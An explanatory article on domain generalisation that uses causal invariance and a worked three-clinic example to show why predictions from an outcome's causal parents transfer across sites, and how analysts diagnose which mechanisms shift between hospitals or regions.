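# Learning which conditional distributions stay invariant across domains, and using them to predict in new ones

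## What changes and what stays fixed when data come from several sites

Domain generalisation means predicting an outcome in a place or period that supplied no training data, using data from other places or periods. For example, a hospital group may hold records from six hospitals and want a risk score for a seventh. The usual approach is to fit one model to all the records. This works when the new hospital resembles the other six, but the model can fail badly if it doesn't, and tests on the existing records may not reveal this in advance. One family of methods therefore looks for relationships that stay the same across sources and predicts from those. Ideas about cause and effect give a reason to expect some relationships to be more stable than others.

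Let Y be the outcome and X the set of all predictors. A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a region or a year (much of the literature says "environment"). Each domain has its own joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination of predictor values and outcome occurs there. The target domain is the one where predictions are needed. The conditional distribution P(Y given X) describes the outcomes among cases that share the same predictor values, such as the fraction of seventy-year-old patients with a certain blood pressure who have a stroke within the year. Prediction models estimate this conditional distribution, or its average, so a model fitted in one domain carries over to another only to the extent that the conditional distribution does.

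### Kinds of shift

Any joint distribution can be factored as P(X) times P(Y given X) or as P(Y) times P(X given Y), and the standard names for shifts identify which factor differs between domains. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, illustrate these shifts with medical cases. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same, as when a model fitted to younger patients is applied to older ones but the same readings still mean the same thing. Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), as when a revised treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same readings. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one hospital than in another but produces the same symptoms in both. Butler and colleagues also describe the converse, in which the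 disease is equally common but two scanners render the same pathology differently, so P(X given Y) changes.

These kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and in 20% of people without it. Where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), about 31%. Where 30% have it, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), about 63%. The disease produces the symptom at the same rate in both places, but P(Y given X) has roughly doubled, so a pure label shift is also a concept shift. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct for this. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that analysts can often correct at least partly for covariate or label shift by reweighting the training cases, because part of the distribution has stayed the same. If P(Y given X) has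 changed for some other reason, reweighting is not guaranteed to work. Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together.

The labels also leave out why a distribution changed. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that performs well at the hospital where it was developed and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, the usual correction for covariate shift, but performance hardly improves. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings in each, and the right correction is to calibrate the measurements. Comparing distributions could not have shown this without knowledge of how the readings are produced.

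### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model writes down how each variable comes about. It has one equation per variable,

X_i := f_i(causal parents of X_i, U_i),

where the causal parents are the variable's direct causes and the noise term U_i stands for everything else that affects it. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable may cause itself by way of others. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left. Rearranging the equation would keep the algebra and lose the direction.

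A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its causal parents. An intervention changes the mechanisms of one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which alter its function or its noise. Most differences between hospitals are soft interventions, and they need not be deliberate. A new referral policy and an older local population both count as interventions.

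Three imaginary clinics will serve as the running example. All three treat the same illness. X1 is a patient's risk at admission. Y is the severity of the illness, which staff can establish for certain only later. X2 is a test result that depends on severity and also on clinic policy. With every variable measured as a deviation from its average, the equations are

X1 := noise with variance v

Y := X1 + e

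X2 := cY + n

where e and n are independent noise terms, each with variance 1, and all the noise follows a normal distribution. Clinic A has v = 1 and c = 1. Clinic B has v = 4 and c = 2, so its patients vary more in risk and its test responds more strongly to severity. Clinic C is the new one, the target domain, with v = 1 and c = −1. A negative c could arise if staff at C treat the sickest patients before drawing the sample, so that the worst cases come back with the lowest readings.

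Here X1 is the causal parent of the outcome Y, and X2 is an anti-causal variable, meaning an effect of Y. Variables like X2 are common. Butler and colleagues give the example of weight loss in lung cancer. If a health service widens its screening criteria, it catches some cancers sooner, so those patients have lost less weight by diagnosis. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many machine-learning classifiers predict a cause from its effects, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from symptoms.

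Since each variable depends only on its causal parents and its own noise, the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable. For the clinics,

P(X1, Y, X2) = P(X1) × P(Y given X1) × P(X2 given Y).

The same joint distribution also equals P(X2) × P(Y given X2) × P(X1 given Y). Both products are equally valid, but an intervention can change more factors in this one than in the causal product. Raising v from 1 to 4 while keeping c at 1 is an intervention on X1 alone. It changes only the first factor of the causal product, but all three factors of the other: the variance of X2 goes from 3 to 6, the slope of Y on X2 from 2/3 to 5/6, and the slope of X1 on Y from 1/2 to 4/5.

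*Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls products of the second kind entangled, and gives an example from geography. Altitude affects the average temperature at a weather station. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ, but the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries because the same physics applies. The distribution of altitude given temperature is not stable in this way, because a cold station is more likely to be very high in a country that has many very high stations.

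### Why prediction from the causal parents carries over

Suppose interventions may act on any variable except Y. Then the equation for Y is the same in every domain:

Y := f(causal parents of Y, U).

Among cases whose causal parents take a particular value x, Y equals f(x, U). Because U is independent of the parents, selecting cases by their parents' values does not change the distribution of U. The distribution of Y in this group therefore depends only on the function f and the distribution of U. An intervention on a variable other than Y changes neither. It may change how often the parents equal x, or set them to x for every patient, but it does not change the distribution of Y among the cases where they equal x. P(Y given its causal parents) is therefore the same in every domain where such cases occur. At each of the three clinics, for example, a patient with X1 = x has a severity of x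 plus noise of variance 1.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the general version in two sentences and calls it trivial. It is trivial given its premises, but the premises are strong. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, list them: the function f is the same in every domain, the noise in Y has the same distribution in every domain, and that noise is independent of the causal parents. Real data can break any of the three. The third fails whenever a hidden confounder influences both Y and one of its parents.

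The argument also requires conditioning on all the direct causes. Suppose that admission risk at the clinics depended on age. Age would then be an indirect cause of severity, and P(Y given age) would change whenever the link between age and admission risk changed. Peters and colleagues warn about this case and about conditioning on only some of the direct causes.

Conditioning on every available predictor has no comparable protection. For the clinics, Bayes' rule gives

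P(Y given X1, X2) = P(Y given X1) × P(X2 given Y) / P(X2 given X1).

The first factor on the right is the stable one. The second is the mechanism of X2, which depends on clinic policy, so a change in policy also changes the left-hand side. The formula does not contain the variance v. If the clinics differed only in v, the conditional distribution given both predictors would be invariant too, and leaving out the test result would reduce accuracy with no gain in stability. Whether a model that uses both predictors works well in new domains therefore depends on which parts of the system differ between domains.

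### The three clinics in numbers

Start with the best prediction of Y from both predictors at a single clinic. Knowing X1 leaves only e unknown. The quantity X2 − cX1 equals ce + n, so it carries some information about e, and the best guess of e is c/(1 + c²) times that quantity. Adding this guess to X1 gives the prediction

X1/(1 + c²) + cX2/(1 + c²),

with mean squared error 1/(1 + c²). At clinic A, where c = 1, the rule is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 and the error is 0.5. Predicting with X1 alone leaves the whole of e unexplained, so its error is 1. An analyst who had seen only clinic A would have every reason to include the test result, since it halves the error.

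Now take A's rule to clinic C. There X2 = −X1 − e + n, so the rule returns

0.5 X1 + 0.5(−X1 − e + n) = −0.5e + 0.5n.

Admission risk cancels out of the prediction. The error, Y minus the prediction, is X1 + 1.5e − 0.5n, and its mean square is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Severity at clinic C has a variance of only 2, so predicting the average severity for every patient would have done better than the fitted model. Predicting with X1 alone still gives a mean squared error of 1.

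| Clinic | v | c | Best rule using both predictors | Error of that rule | Error of A's rule | Error of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.2 X1 + 0.4 X2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The test is more informative at clinic B than at A, and in the same direction, but A's rule still predicts worse there than X1 alone because its weights are wrong for B. The comparison between A and C is more troubling in practice, because each variable on its own has the same distribution at both clinics, with variance 1 for X1, 2 for Y and 3 for X2. An analyst who compared the two clinics one variable at a time would find no difference. The clinics differ only in the sign of the relationships between X2 and the other two variables.

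The last row also shows that the stable rule leaves out useful information. The test result is as informative at C as at A. Someone with labelled data from C could use it to reduce the error to 0.5, but without such data nobody knows which sign to give its coefficient.

Butler and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a model predicts severe dementia two years ahead. One predictor is a prescription for donepezil, a drug that treats the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. If a clinic prescribes it only to patients with advanced symptoms, a model trained there will associate the prescription with a high risk of severe dementia. The model will then overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first symptoms.

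How much anyone should pay for stability depends on which new domains are possible. For a general rule aX1 + bX2, the mean squared error at a clinic with parameters v and c is

(1 − a − bc)²v + (1 − bc)² + b².

If b is not zero, this grows without limit as c does. If b is zero, the error is smallest at a = 1 whatever the value of v. So over all possible clinics of this type, X1 alone has the lowest worst-case risk, meaning the largest expected error over the set of possible targets. Bühlmann states that, for linear models in general, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all domains that leave the equation for Y intact, however large the changes elsewhere. That class is very wide, and another rule can do better over a narrower one. If we knew that c at the new clinic would lie between 1 and 2 and that v would be at most 4, the rule 0.3 X1 + 0.4 X2 would have an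 error of at most 0.88, which beats X1 alone.

The clinic example is a variant of one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The original has the same chain from X1 to Y to X2, but its two training domains differ in the variance of the noise in X1 and Y, which is 10 for both variables in one domain and 20 in the other. Regression on both predictors gives X2 a weight of about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and gives X1 almost no weight. Regression on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Because the noise in Y changes, only the average of Y given X1 is invariant, not the full distribution. That is enough for the same rule for predicting Y from X1 to minimize squared error in every domain.

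### Where the idea came from

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo set out this reasoning in the 1940s under the name "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) gives the example of testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield a very accurate relation between throttle position and top speed, but that relation would break down as soon as any working part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it combines several others, and pointed out that it can never be more autonomous than the relations that went into it. The regression on X1 and X2 at clinic A is confluent because it mixes the equation for severity with the equation for the test.

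Later writers also call the assumption "modularity". In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) credits Haavelmo's 1943 paper with the procedure behind all current formal treatments of intervention, which is to modify one equation and keep the rest. For most of this history, researchers inferred stable relationships from known causes. Peters and colleagues reversed the inference. If the target's conditional distribution given its causal parents must be invariant, an analyst who does not know the parents can test sets of predictors for invariance across domains and discard those that fail.

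## Defining the domains and checking the assumptions

An analyst has to decide what counts as a domain before fitting any model. *ProME* (2026) points out that the methods assume the training data are already divided into domains and do not specify how to divide them. In hospital records, the usual candidates are the hospital, the year of admission, the ward and the measuring device. Devices matter most in imaging. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) reports that scanners at different medical centres vary in vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol, and that diagnosis systems often perform poorly across centres as a result.

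### Choosing the domain label

Peters and colleagues allow splitting the data on any variable that the outcome Y does not affect, directly or indirectly, which includes any variable fixed before the outcome occurs. Among patients with the same values of Y's causal parents, such a variable carries no further information about Y, so P(Y given its causal parents) is the same in every part of the split.

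This fails when the data are split by an effect of the outcome. Suppose the analyst at clinic A has no data from a second clinic and divides the patients by whether their test result X2 is above or below average. Among patients of average admission risk (X1 = 0), severity averages 0. But high test results tend to go with high severity, so these patients average about 0.56 in the high-result group and −0.56 in the low-result group. P(Y given X1) appears to differ between two domains, although all the patients came from one clinic and the same mechanism produced their outcomes.

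The ward is a risky domain label because it can be an effect of the outcome. If the outcome is organ failure, for example, patients may move to intensive care because their organs are failing. The ward of first admission is assigned earlier, but a triage nurse may choose it partly on an unrecorded impression of the patient. Peters and colleagues also exclude splits that depend on hidden variables influencing Y.

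The analyst must also decide how finely to split the data into domains. Merging two domains keeps a truly invariant set invariant, because if P(Y given X_S) is the same in both domains, it is the same in their mixture. But merging can hide the changes that would have exposed an unstable predictor. If an analyst pools equal numbers of patients from clinics A and C, the positive and negative relationships between X2 and severity cancel, and the correlations don't show that the test works in opposite directions at the two clinics. Peters and colleagues describe pooling as a trade-off between losing this information and gaining statistical power.

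Splitting the data too finely leaves groups so small that a test cannot detect a changed relationship, so an unstable predictor passes. *CARE* (2026), on predicting people's intended behaviour, defines domains by crossing three levels of rainfall with the part of the day. The largest group in the training data has 4,396 samples and the smallest has 97, and some combinations never occur in the test data. Small groups are also a problem in theory. The proofs in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) require every domain to hold at least a fixed share of the data.

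Sometimes no usable domain label exists, or recording one is too expensive. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) mentions discovering domains automatically as an alternative. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) offers two checks on labels constructed this way. The predictors X should carry information about the label, and the label should carry no more information about the outcome than about a model's predictions from X. On three of four benchmarks, the two amounts of information compared in the second check differed by at most 0.003.

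Both checks can miss important differences between domains. The first check's information measure scores each predictor separately and adds the scores. Each variable on its own has the same distribution at clinics A and C, so the check would score the label "A or C" as uninformative, even though that is the label that exposes the reversed test. The second check would also miss the problem, because severity has the same distribution at both clinics even though P(Y given X1, X2) is very different.

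### Six assumptions and the symptoms of their failure

**Y's own mechanism does not change.** Suppose a hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart muscle damage and so records more heart attacks among the same patients. If this happens at only some of the training hospitals, even the causal parents fail a test of invariance, and usually every other set of predictors does too. The procedure of Peters and colleagues then names no causes. It can also name none because the domains are too alike, so the analyst needs to check whether any set passed. In their study of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set fitted reasonably well, with a p-value above 0.1.

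If the mechanism changes only in the target domain, the training data don't show the change. They also don't help with prediction there unless something limits how far the mechanism can change. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* that, without such a limit, the error falls only with more labelled cases from the target, however many there are from the other domains.

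**The data record the causal parents.** Hospital records often leave out frailty, which affects how patients recover. If frailty is unrelated to the recorded parents and equally common everywhere, it becomes part of the noise in Y, and predictions are less accurate but still stable. If one hospital has frailer patients, P(Y given the recorded parents) differs there. For example, if X1 is deleted from the records of clinics A and B, neither ignoring the test nor using it gives an invariant prediction, because the variance of severity is 2 at A and 5 at B, and the slope of severity on the test result is 0.67 at A and 0.48 at B. A changed mechanism for Y has the same effect, and the data alone are not enough to determine which occurred, so someone has to ask the hospitals.

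**No hidden confounder shifts.** Doctors give higher doses to patients who look ill, and how ill a patient looks also predicts the outcome. Let H be this unrecorded impression, and suppose

dose := H + u

Y := −dose + 2H + e

where H, u and e are independent with variance 1. Each extra unit of the drug lowers severity by one point. But a patient on a dose of d has an average H of d/2, so average severity is −d + 2(d/2) = 0 at every dose, and the drug appears to do nothing. At a hospital where a protocol sets the dose without regard to H, the slope is −1.

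If every training hospital doses by impression in the same way, the slope is 0 in all of them and the data look invariant. The failure appears only if the training hospitals differ in how they choose the dose. In that case, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which looks for coefficients that give the prediction errors the same distribution in every domain without requiring the errors to be independent of the predictors. Here a coefficient of −1 passes, because Y + dose equals 2H + e in every hospital. The test requires H itself to have the same distribution in every domain, and the amount of computation becomes very large as predictors are added.

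*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the confounder's influence on the predictors can change without restriction, the training distribution does not determine which rule has the lowest worst-case risk. Any slope other than the causal one can then have arbitrarily high risk. This limits what any method can do about the problem.

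**The training domains differ enough.** Two hospitals that share a laboratory and a set of protocols may differ only in the age of their patients. Similarly, when clinics differ only in v, the variance of admission risk, both X1 alone and X1 together with X2 are invariant sets. Adding clinic C leaves only X1. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated data, where two domains left two candidate sets and a third domain eliminated one of them. The analyst can detect this failure in the training data because several sets pass.

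More cases of the same kind are a poor substitute for domains that differ. Zhang and colleagues simulated ten predictors, one to three of them causes of the outcome and the rest effects of it. They found the true causes more reliably with three domains of 25 cases each, one of which reversed the sign of every causal effect, than with two identical domains of 50 each. It also matters which variables the interventions change. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each predictor is enough to identify all the direct causes of the outcome, and that in some systems a single intervention on the right direct cause is enough. An intervention on an effect of the outcome only helps rule out that effect as a cause.

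**The target's predictor values lie within the training range, or the function extrapolates.** We can infer little about children from a model fitted to adults. Kouw and Loog give the example of a linear classifier for heart disease, fitted to age and cholesterol data from a hospital in Budapest. It performs poorly on patients in Long Beach, California, because their ages are distributed differently.

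Christiansen and colleagues show that how tightly we can limit the error outside the training range depends on what we assume about f, the function that links the predictors to Y. If f could be any continuous function, its values inside the range place no limit on the error outside it. If f is linear, its values inside the range determine it everywhere. An intermediate assumption is that f changes by at most K per unit of X. With no hidden confounding at the target, the worst-case squared error then exceeds the best achievable by at most 4δ²K², where δ is the largest distance from a target value to the training range. Suppose that severity changes by at most 0.1 points per year of age and that the oldest patients at the new hospital are ten years older than any in the training data. Two curves that agree up to the edge of the range can then differ by at most 2 points ten years beyond it,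 so the excess squared error is at most 4.

Detecting this failure requires comparing the target's predictor values with those in the training data, but it doesn't require the target's outcomes. The comparison has to cover combinations of values, because the training data may include old patients and patients with kidney failure but no old patients with kidney failure.

**The target differs from the training domains in the same ways that they differ from each other.** Six training hospitals may have different patients but the same laboratory supplier, while the seventh, the target, uses another. A rule tuned to the differences among the six isn't protected against a change of supplier. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a rule with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of shifts is at least as safe as the causal rule if the target's shift belongs to that set, but can be less safe if it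 doesn't. The rule 0.3 X1 + 0.4 X2, which beat X1 alone over a narrow range of clinics, has an error of 3.33 at clinic C, where X1 alone has an error of 1. No test on the training data could have shown this, so the analyst has to find out how the new hospital works.

### When the outcome causes the predictors

So far the stable distribution has been P(Y given its causal parents). If the predictors X are effects of Y, we should instead expect P(X given Y) to be stable. The disease symptom in the first section is an example. An analyst who knows that the disease causes the symptom can keep it as a predictor and correct for prevalence, rather than discard it because P(Y given X) varies across domains.

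Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out what the direction implies for a predictor that should ignore some property Z of its input. In medicine, Z might be the template on which a doctor writes a note. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing Z, along with everything in the input that Z affects, would never change the prediction. Nobody can observe the same note written on both templates, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can check:

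- If Y causes the input, predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome.
- If the input causes Y, and Y and Z share a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of Z overall.
- If the input causes Y, and Y and Z are associated only because of how cases entered the dataset, predictions must again be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome. This requires that the parts of the input that Z affects add nothing to the prediction of Y once Z and the rest of the input are known.

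Using the wrong condition can discard good information. Suppose that specialists use one template and general doctors another, and that 30% of the specialists' patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the general doctors' patients. A rule that reports the symptom is positive for 38% of the specialists' patients and 26% of the general doctors'. It fails the test of overall independence, but only because the disease is more common among the specialists' patients. In both groups, the rule is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, so it passes the test that fits the causal direction.

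Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT to classify Amazon reviews. They penalised violations of one condition or the other, then varied the association between the label and the sentiment of the review. In the task where the text causes the label (whether readers found a review helpful), the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance once the association had moved far enough from its training value. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust accuracy, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. In the task where the label causes the text, training with the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training without a penalty.

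They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training domain is also the best one in the target. This holds when Y causes the input, and with extra assumptions when the input causes Y. The proof also requires P(Y) to be the same in both domains, which is not true of hospitals with different rates of disease. The analyst also has to supply the causal direction, since the data do not.

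### Selection diagrams and bounds on the target's error

A selection diagram puts these assumptions in one picture. It starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly causes and a two-headed arrow marks a hidden confounder. The analyst then adds a node S with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between a training domain and the target. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call the set of these variables the domain discrepancy set. An arrow from S allows a difference without asserting one, so the real commitments are the missing arrows. For the three clinics the diagram is

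S → X1 → Y → X2 ← S

with no arrow from S to Y. Once X1 is known, S tells us nothing more about Y, so P(Y given X1) carries over to the target. In the terms of this literature, it is transportable. P(Y given X1, X2) does not carry over, because the arrow from S to X2 allows the test policy to differ.

The diagram and the training data may limit a quantity in the target even when they do not determine it. In a binary version of the clinic example, X1 marks high-risk patients, Y marks severe illness and X2 marks a positive test. Severe illness affects 70% of high-risk patients and 20% of the others. At the training clinic, half the patients are high-risk, and the test is right 75% of the time whatever the patient's risk. The most accurate rule there predicts severe illness only when the patient is high-risk and the test is positive. It is wrong for 25% of high-risk patients and 20% of the others,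 or 22.5% overall. Ignoring the test and predicting severe illness for all high-risk patients and no others is wrong for 25% of patients overall.

At a target clinic where, according to admission records, half the patients are again high-risk, the rule without the test still has an error of exactly 25%. The rule with the test still has a 20% error among low-risk patients, because it does not use the test for them. Among high-risk patients, the new clinic's test might always be right or always be wrong, since the diagram does not rule out either. The overall error of the rule with the test therefore lies between 10% and 60%. This rule was 2.5 percentage points better at the training clinic, but it could be 35 points worse at the target.

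Jalaldoust and colleagues automate this calculation for larger diagrams with discrete variables. They represent each mechanism by a hidden variable that selects one of the possible functions from a variable's parents to its value. A binary Y with one binary parent x has four such functions: always 0, always 1, equal to x, and the opposite of x. The procedure searches over all probability distributions for these hidden variables that reproduce the training data and that match across domains wherever the diagram has no arrow from S. The largest target error among these distributions is the tightest upper bound that the data and diagram allow. A second algorithm repeatedly constructs the worst target for the current predictor and refits the predictor to all the targets found so far. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies the same idea to the effects of actions and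 gives an algorithm that returns lower and upper bounds.

One simulation shows that the causal parents are not always the safest predictors. Y depends on ten binary causes and noise. A variable W shares that noise, and its mechanism may change between domains. A fixed mechanism produces another variable, Z, from Y and W. A rule using the causes and W had errors of 1% and 4% in the two training domains and 49% in the target. Using the causes alone gave an error of 20% in all three domains. The second algorithm chose Z alone. Although Z is an effect of Y, it gave errors of 3% and 5% in the training domains and 4% in the target.

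For larger problems, the method represents the mechanisms with neural networks and searches for the worst case by gradient methods. This search can stop too early and give a bound that is too low, which makes a rule look safer than it is. The search estimated the worst-case error of the rule using W at 90%, but the true value is close to 100%, because the rule is wrong almost every time in a target domain where W almost always takes the opposite value to the noise.

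A diagram can also support predictions that no search for invariant sets would find. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example in which Y is X1 − X2 plus noise in the training domain and X3 − X2 plus the same noise in the target. No set of predictors has the same relationship to Y in both domains, but someone who knows the parents of Y in each can learn the subtraction from the training data and apply it to X3 and X2. This takes more knowledge than researchers in most hospital studies have. Even the simpler diagram for the clinics depends on the assumption that there is no arrow from S to Y, which no data can confirm without outcomes from the target.

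## Finding which mechanisms differ between domains

Drawing a selection diagram requires knowing which mechanisms might differ between domains. An analyst with labelled data from at least two domains can learn part of this by comparing them. In the simplest comparison, a model does worse in one domain than in another, and the analyst checks whether a different mix of cases or a different P(Y given X) explains the drop. Finding out which variables' mechanisms changed requires more tests and stronger assumptions.

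### Splitting a drop in performance

Suppose a model makes larger errors at a second hospital than at the one where it was trained. We can assign each patient at the second hospital the model's average error on patients at the first hospital with the same predictor values. The average of these assigned errors is the error the model would have had if only P(X) had changed. Any remaining increase is due to a change in P(Y given X).

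In the clinic example, the rule 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 has a mean squared error of 0.5 at clinic A for every combination of predictor values, so a different mix of patients cannot raise the error. The best rule at clinic C is 0.5 X1 − 0.5 X2, which differs from A's rule by X2, so A's rule has an error of 0.5 + X2² there. X2² averages 3, so the split attributes the whole increase from 0.5 to 3.5 to a change in P(Y given X1, X2). But severity depends on admission risk in the same way at both clinics, and it was the test's mechanism that changed. The split shows that the model's conditional distribution no longer holds, but it doesn't identify which mechanism is responsible.

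The calculation also needs both hospitals to have similar patients. If one treats children and the other doesn't, there are no errors to borrow for the children. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both domains. They train a classifier to guess the domain from X and use its probabilities to reweight the data. If R₁(x) and R₂(x) are the model's expected errors at predictor values x in the two domains, the increase in error is the sum of three terms:

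- E_S[R₁] − E₁[R₁], the effect of moving from the first domain's cases to the shared ones;
- E_S[R₂ − R₁], the effect of changing P(Y given X) for the shared cases;
- E₂[R₂] − E_S[R₂], the effect of moving from the shared cases to the second domain's.

Cai and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts employment. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where there are enough labels to test a model but too few to train one. If the first term is large, Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict, and reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If the second term is large, people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states, so the remedy is to collect more labels in Maryland or find additional predictors. A large third term indicates groups that were rare in West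 Virginia, so a survey should seek them out.

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which either part of the split is large. The analyst chooses in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that would matter. If the search finds such a subgroup, it then looks for shifts in particular variables that could explain the drop.

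*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X), with test statistics an analyst can compare. Testing all four helps identify the type of shift. For example, if every distribution except P(X given Y) has changed, the difference is a label shift.

### What studies of tabular data find

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method of Cai and colleagues to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. In 169 pairs of domains, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. P(Y given X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs. Some of their cases are:

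| Data | Change of domain | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

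They constructed the shift in the last row by sampling, because among the natural shifts only those over time were mainly changes in P(X). They also selected the pairs behind the 87.2% for a large drop. That figure shows that large failures between places usually involve a change in P(Y given X), but not how often two places differ in this way. None of the datasets consists of hospital records.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes, and one of their cases supports this. When they added a census variable for how well people speak English, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, while accuracy in California barely changed. Most of the apparent change in how income depends on the predictors therefore came from omitting that variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024),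 which covers 7,650 shifts between places in census data, also attributes such changes to missing variables and hidden confounders.

A shift in one unrecorded variable can change several distributions at once. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that if an unrecorded cause of both X and Y becomes more common, P(X), P(Y), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) can all change together. An analyst who tests all four distributions may then find four changes when the underlying system has only one, and needs a causal graph to count the changes in the system itself.

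### Treating the domain as a variable

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, add the domain label to the pooled data as one more variable, here called D. Their method, CD-NOD, learns the causal graph and the changed mechanisms together. It relies on a simple equivalence: P(V given S) is the same in every domain exactly when V is independent of D given S. An ordinary test of conditional independence can therefore serve as a test for a changed distribution. The procedure runs as follows:

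1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables, including D.
2. For each measured variable V, test whether V is independent of D, either on its own or given some set of the other measured variables. If any test finds independence, remove the edge between V and D. The variables still joined to D are the ones whose mechanisms changed.
3. Test each pair of measured variables in the same way, now allowing D in the conditioning set, and remove the edge if any test finds independence.
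4. Point an arrow from D to each variable still joined to it. Suppose D → V and V is joined to W, but W is not joined to D. If the set that made W independent of D includes V, then V causes W. If it does not, W causes V.

The variance of X1 is 1 at clinic A and 4 at clinic B, and no conditioning set removes the difference, so X1 stays joined to D. X2 also stays joined to D. Y's variance differs between the clinics too, but Y is independent of D given X1, so step 2 removes the edge between Y and D. In step 3, X1 and X2 are independent given Y and D, so they are not joined. Conditioning on Y alone would leave a false edge between them in the pooled data, because both distributions depend on the clinic. Step 4 uses the set that separated Y from D, which was {X1}. X1 is in that set, so X1 causes Y, and X2 is not, so Y causes X2. The procedure has recovered the whole chain from two clinics and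 found that the mechanisms of X1 and X2 differ between them, while that of Y does not.

If the clinics differed only in c, D would be joined only to X2. The procedure would still find that Y causes X2, but it could not determine whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1, because nothing about that pair differs between the clinics.

Step 4 also leaves the direction undetermined when two neighbouring variables are both joined to D. For these pairs, Huang and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism of its effect change independently. If cause and effect are swapped, the corresponding distribution and mechanism tend to change together. Across clinics with different values of v, for example, the variance of Y is v + 1 and the slope of X1 on Y is v/(v + 1), so both rise with v. The method measures this dependence in each direction and chooses the direction with less of it.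 It needs a good number of domains, because with only two, any two quantities that both change will appear to change together.

A test based on correlations would find no change in any of the three variables. X1, for example, averages 0 at both clinics, so its correlation with the clinic label is zero even though its variance has quadrupled. Huang and colleagues use a kernel test, which can detect differences of any form, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so testing ten times as many patients takes about a thousand times as long.

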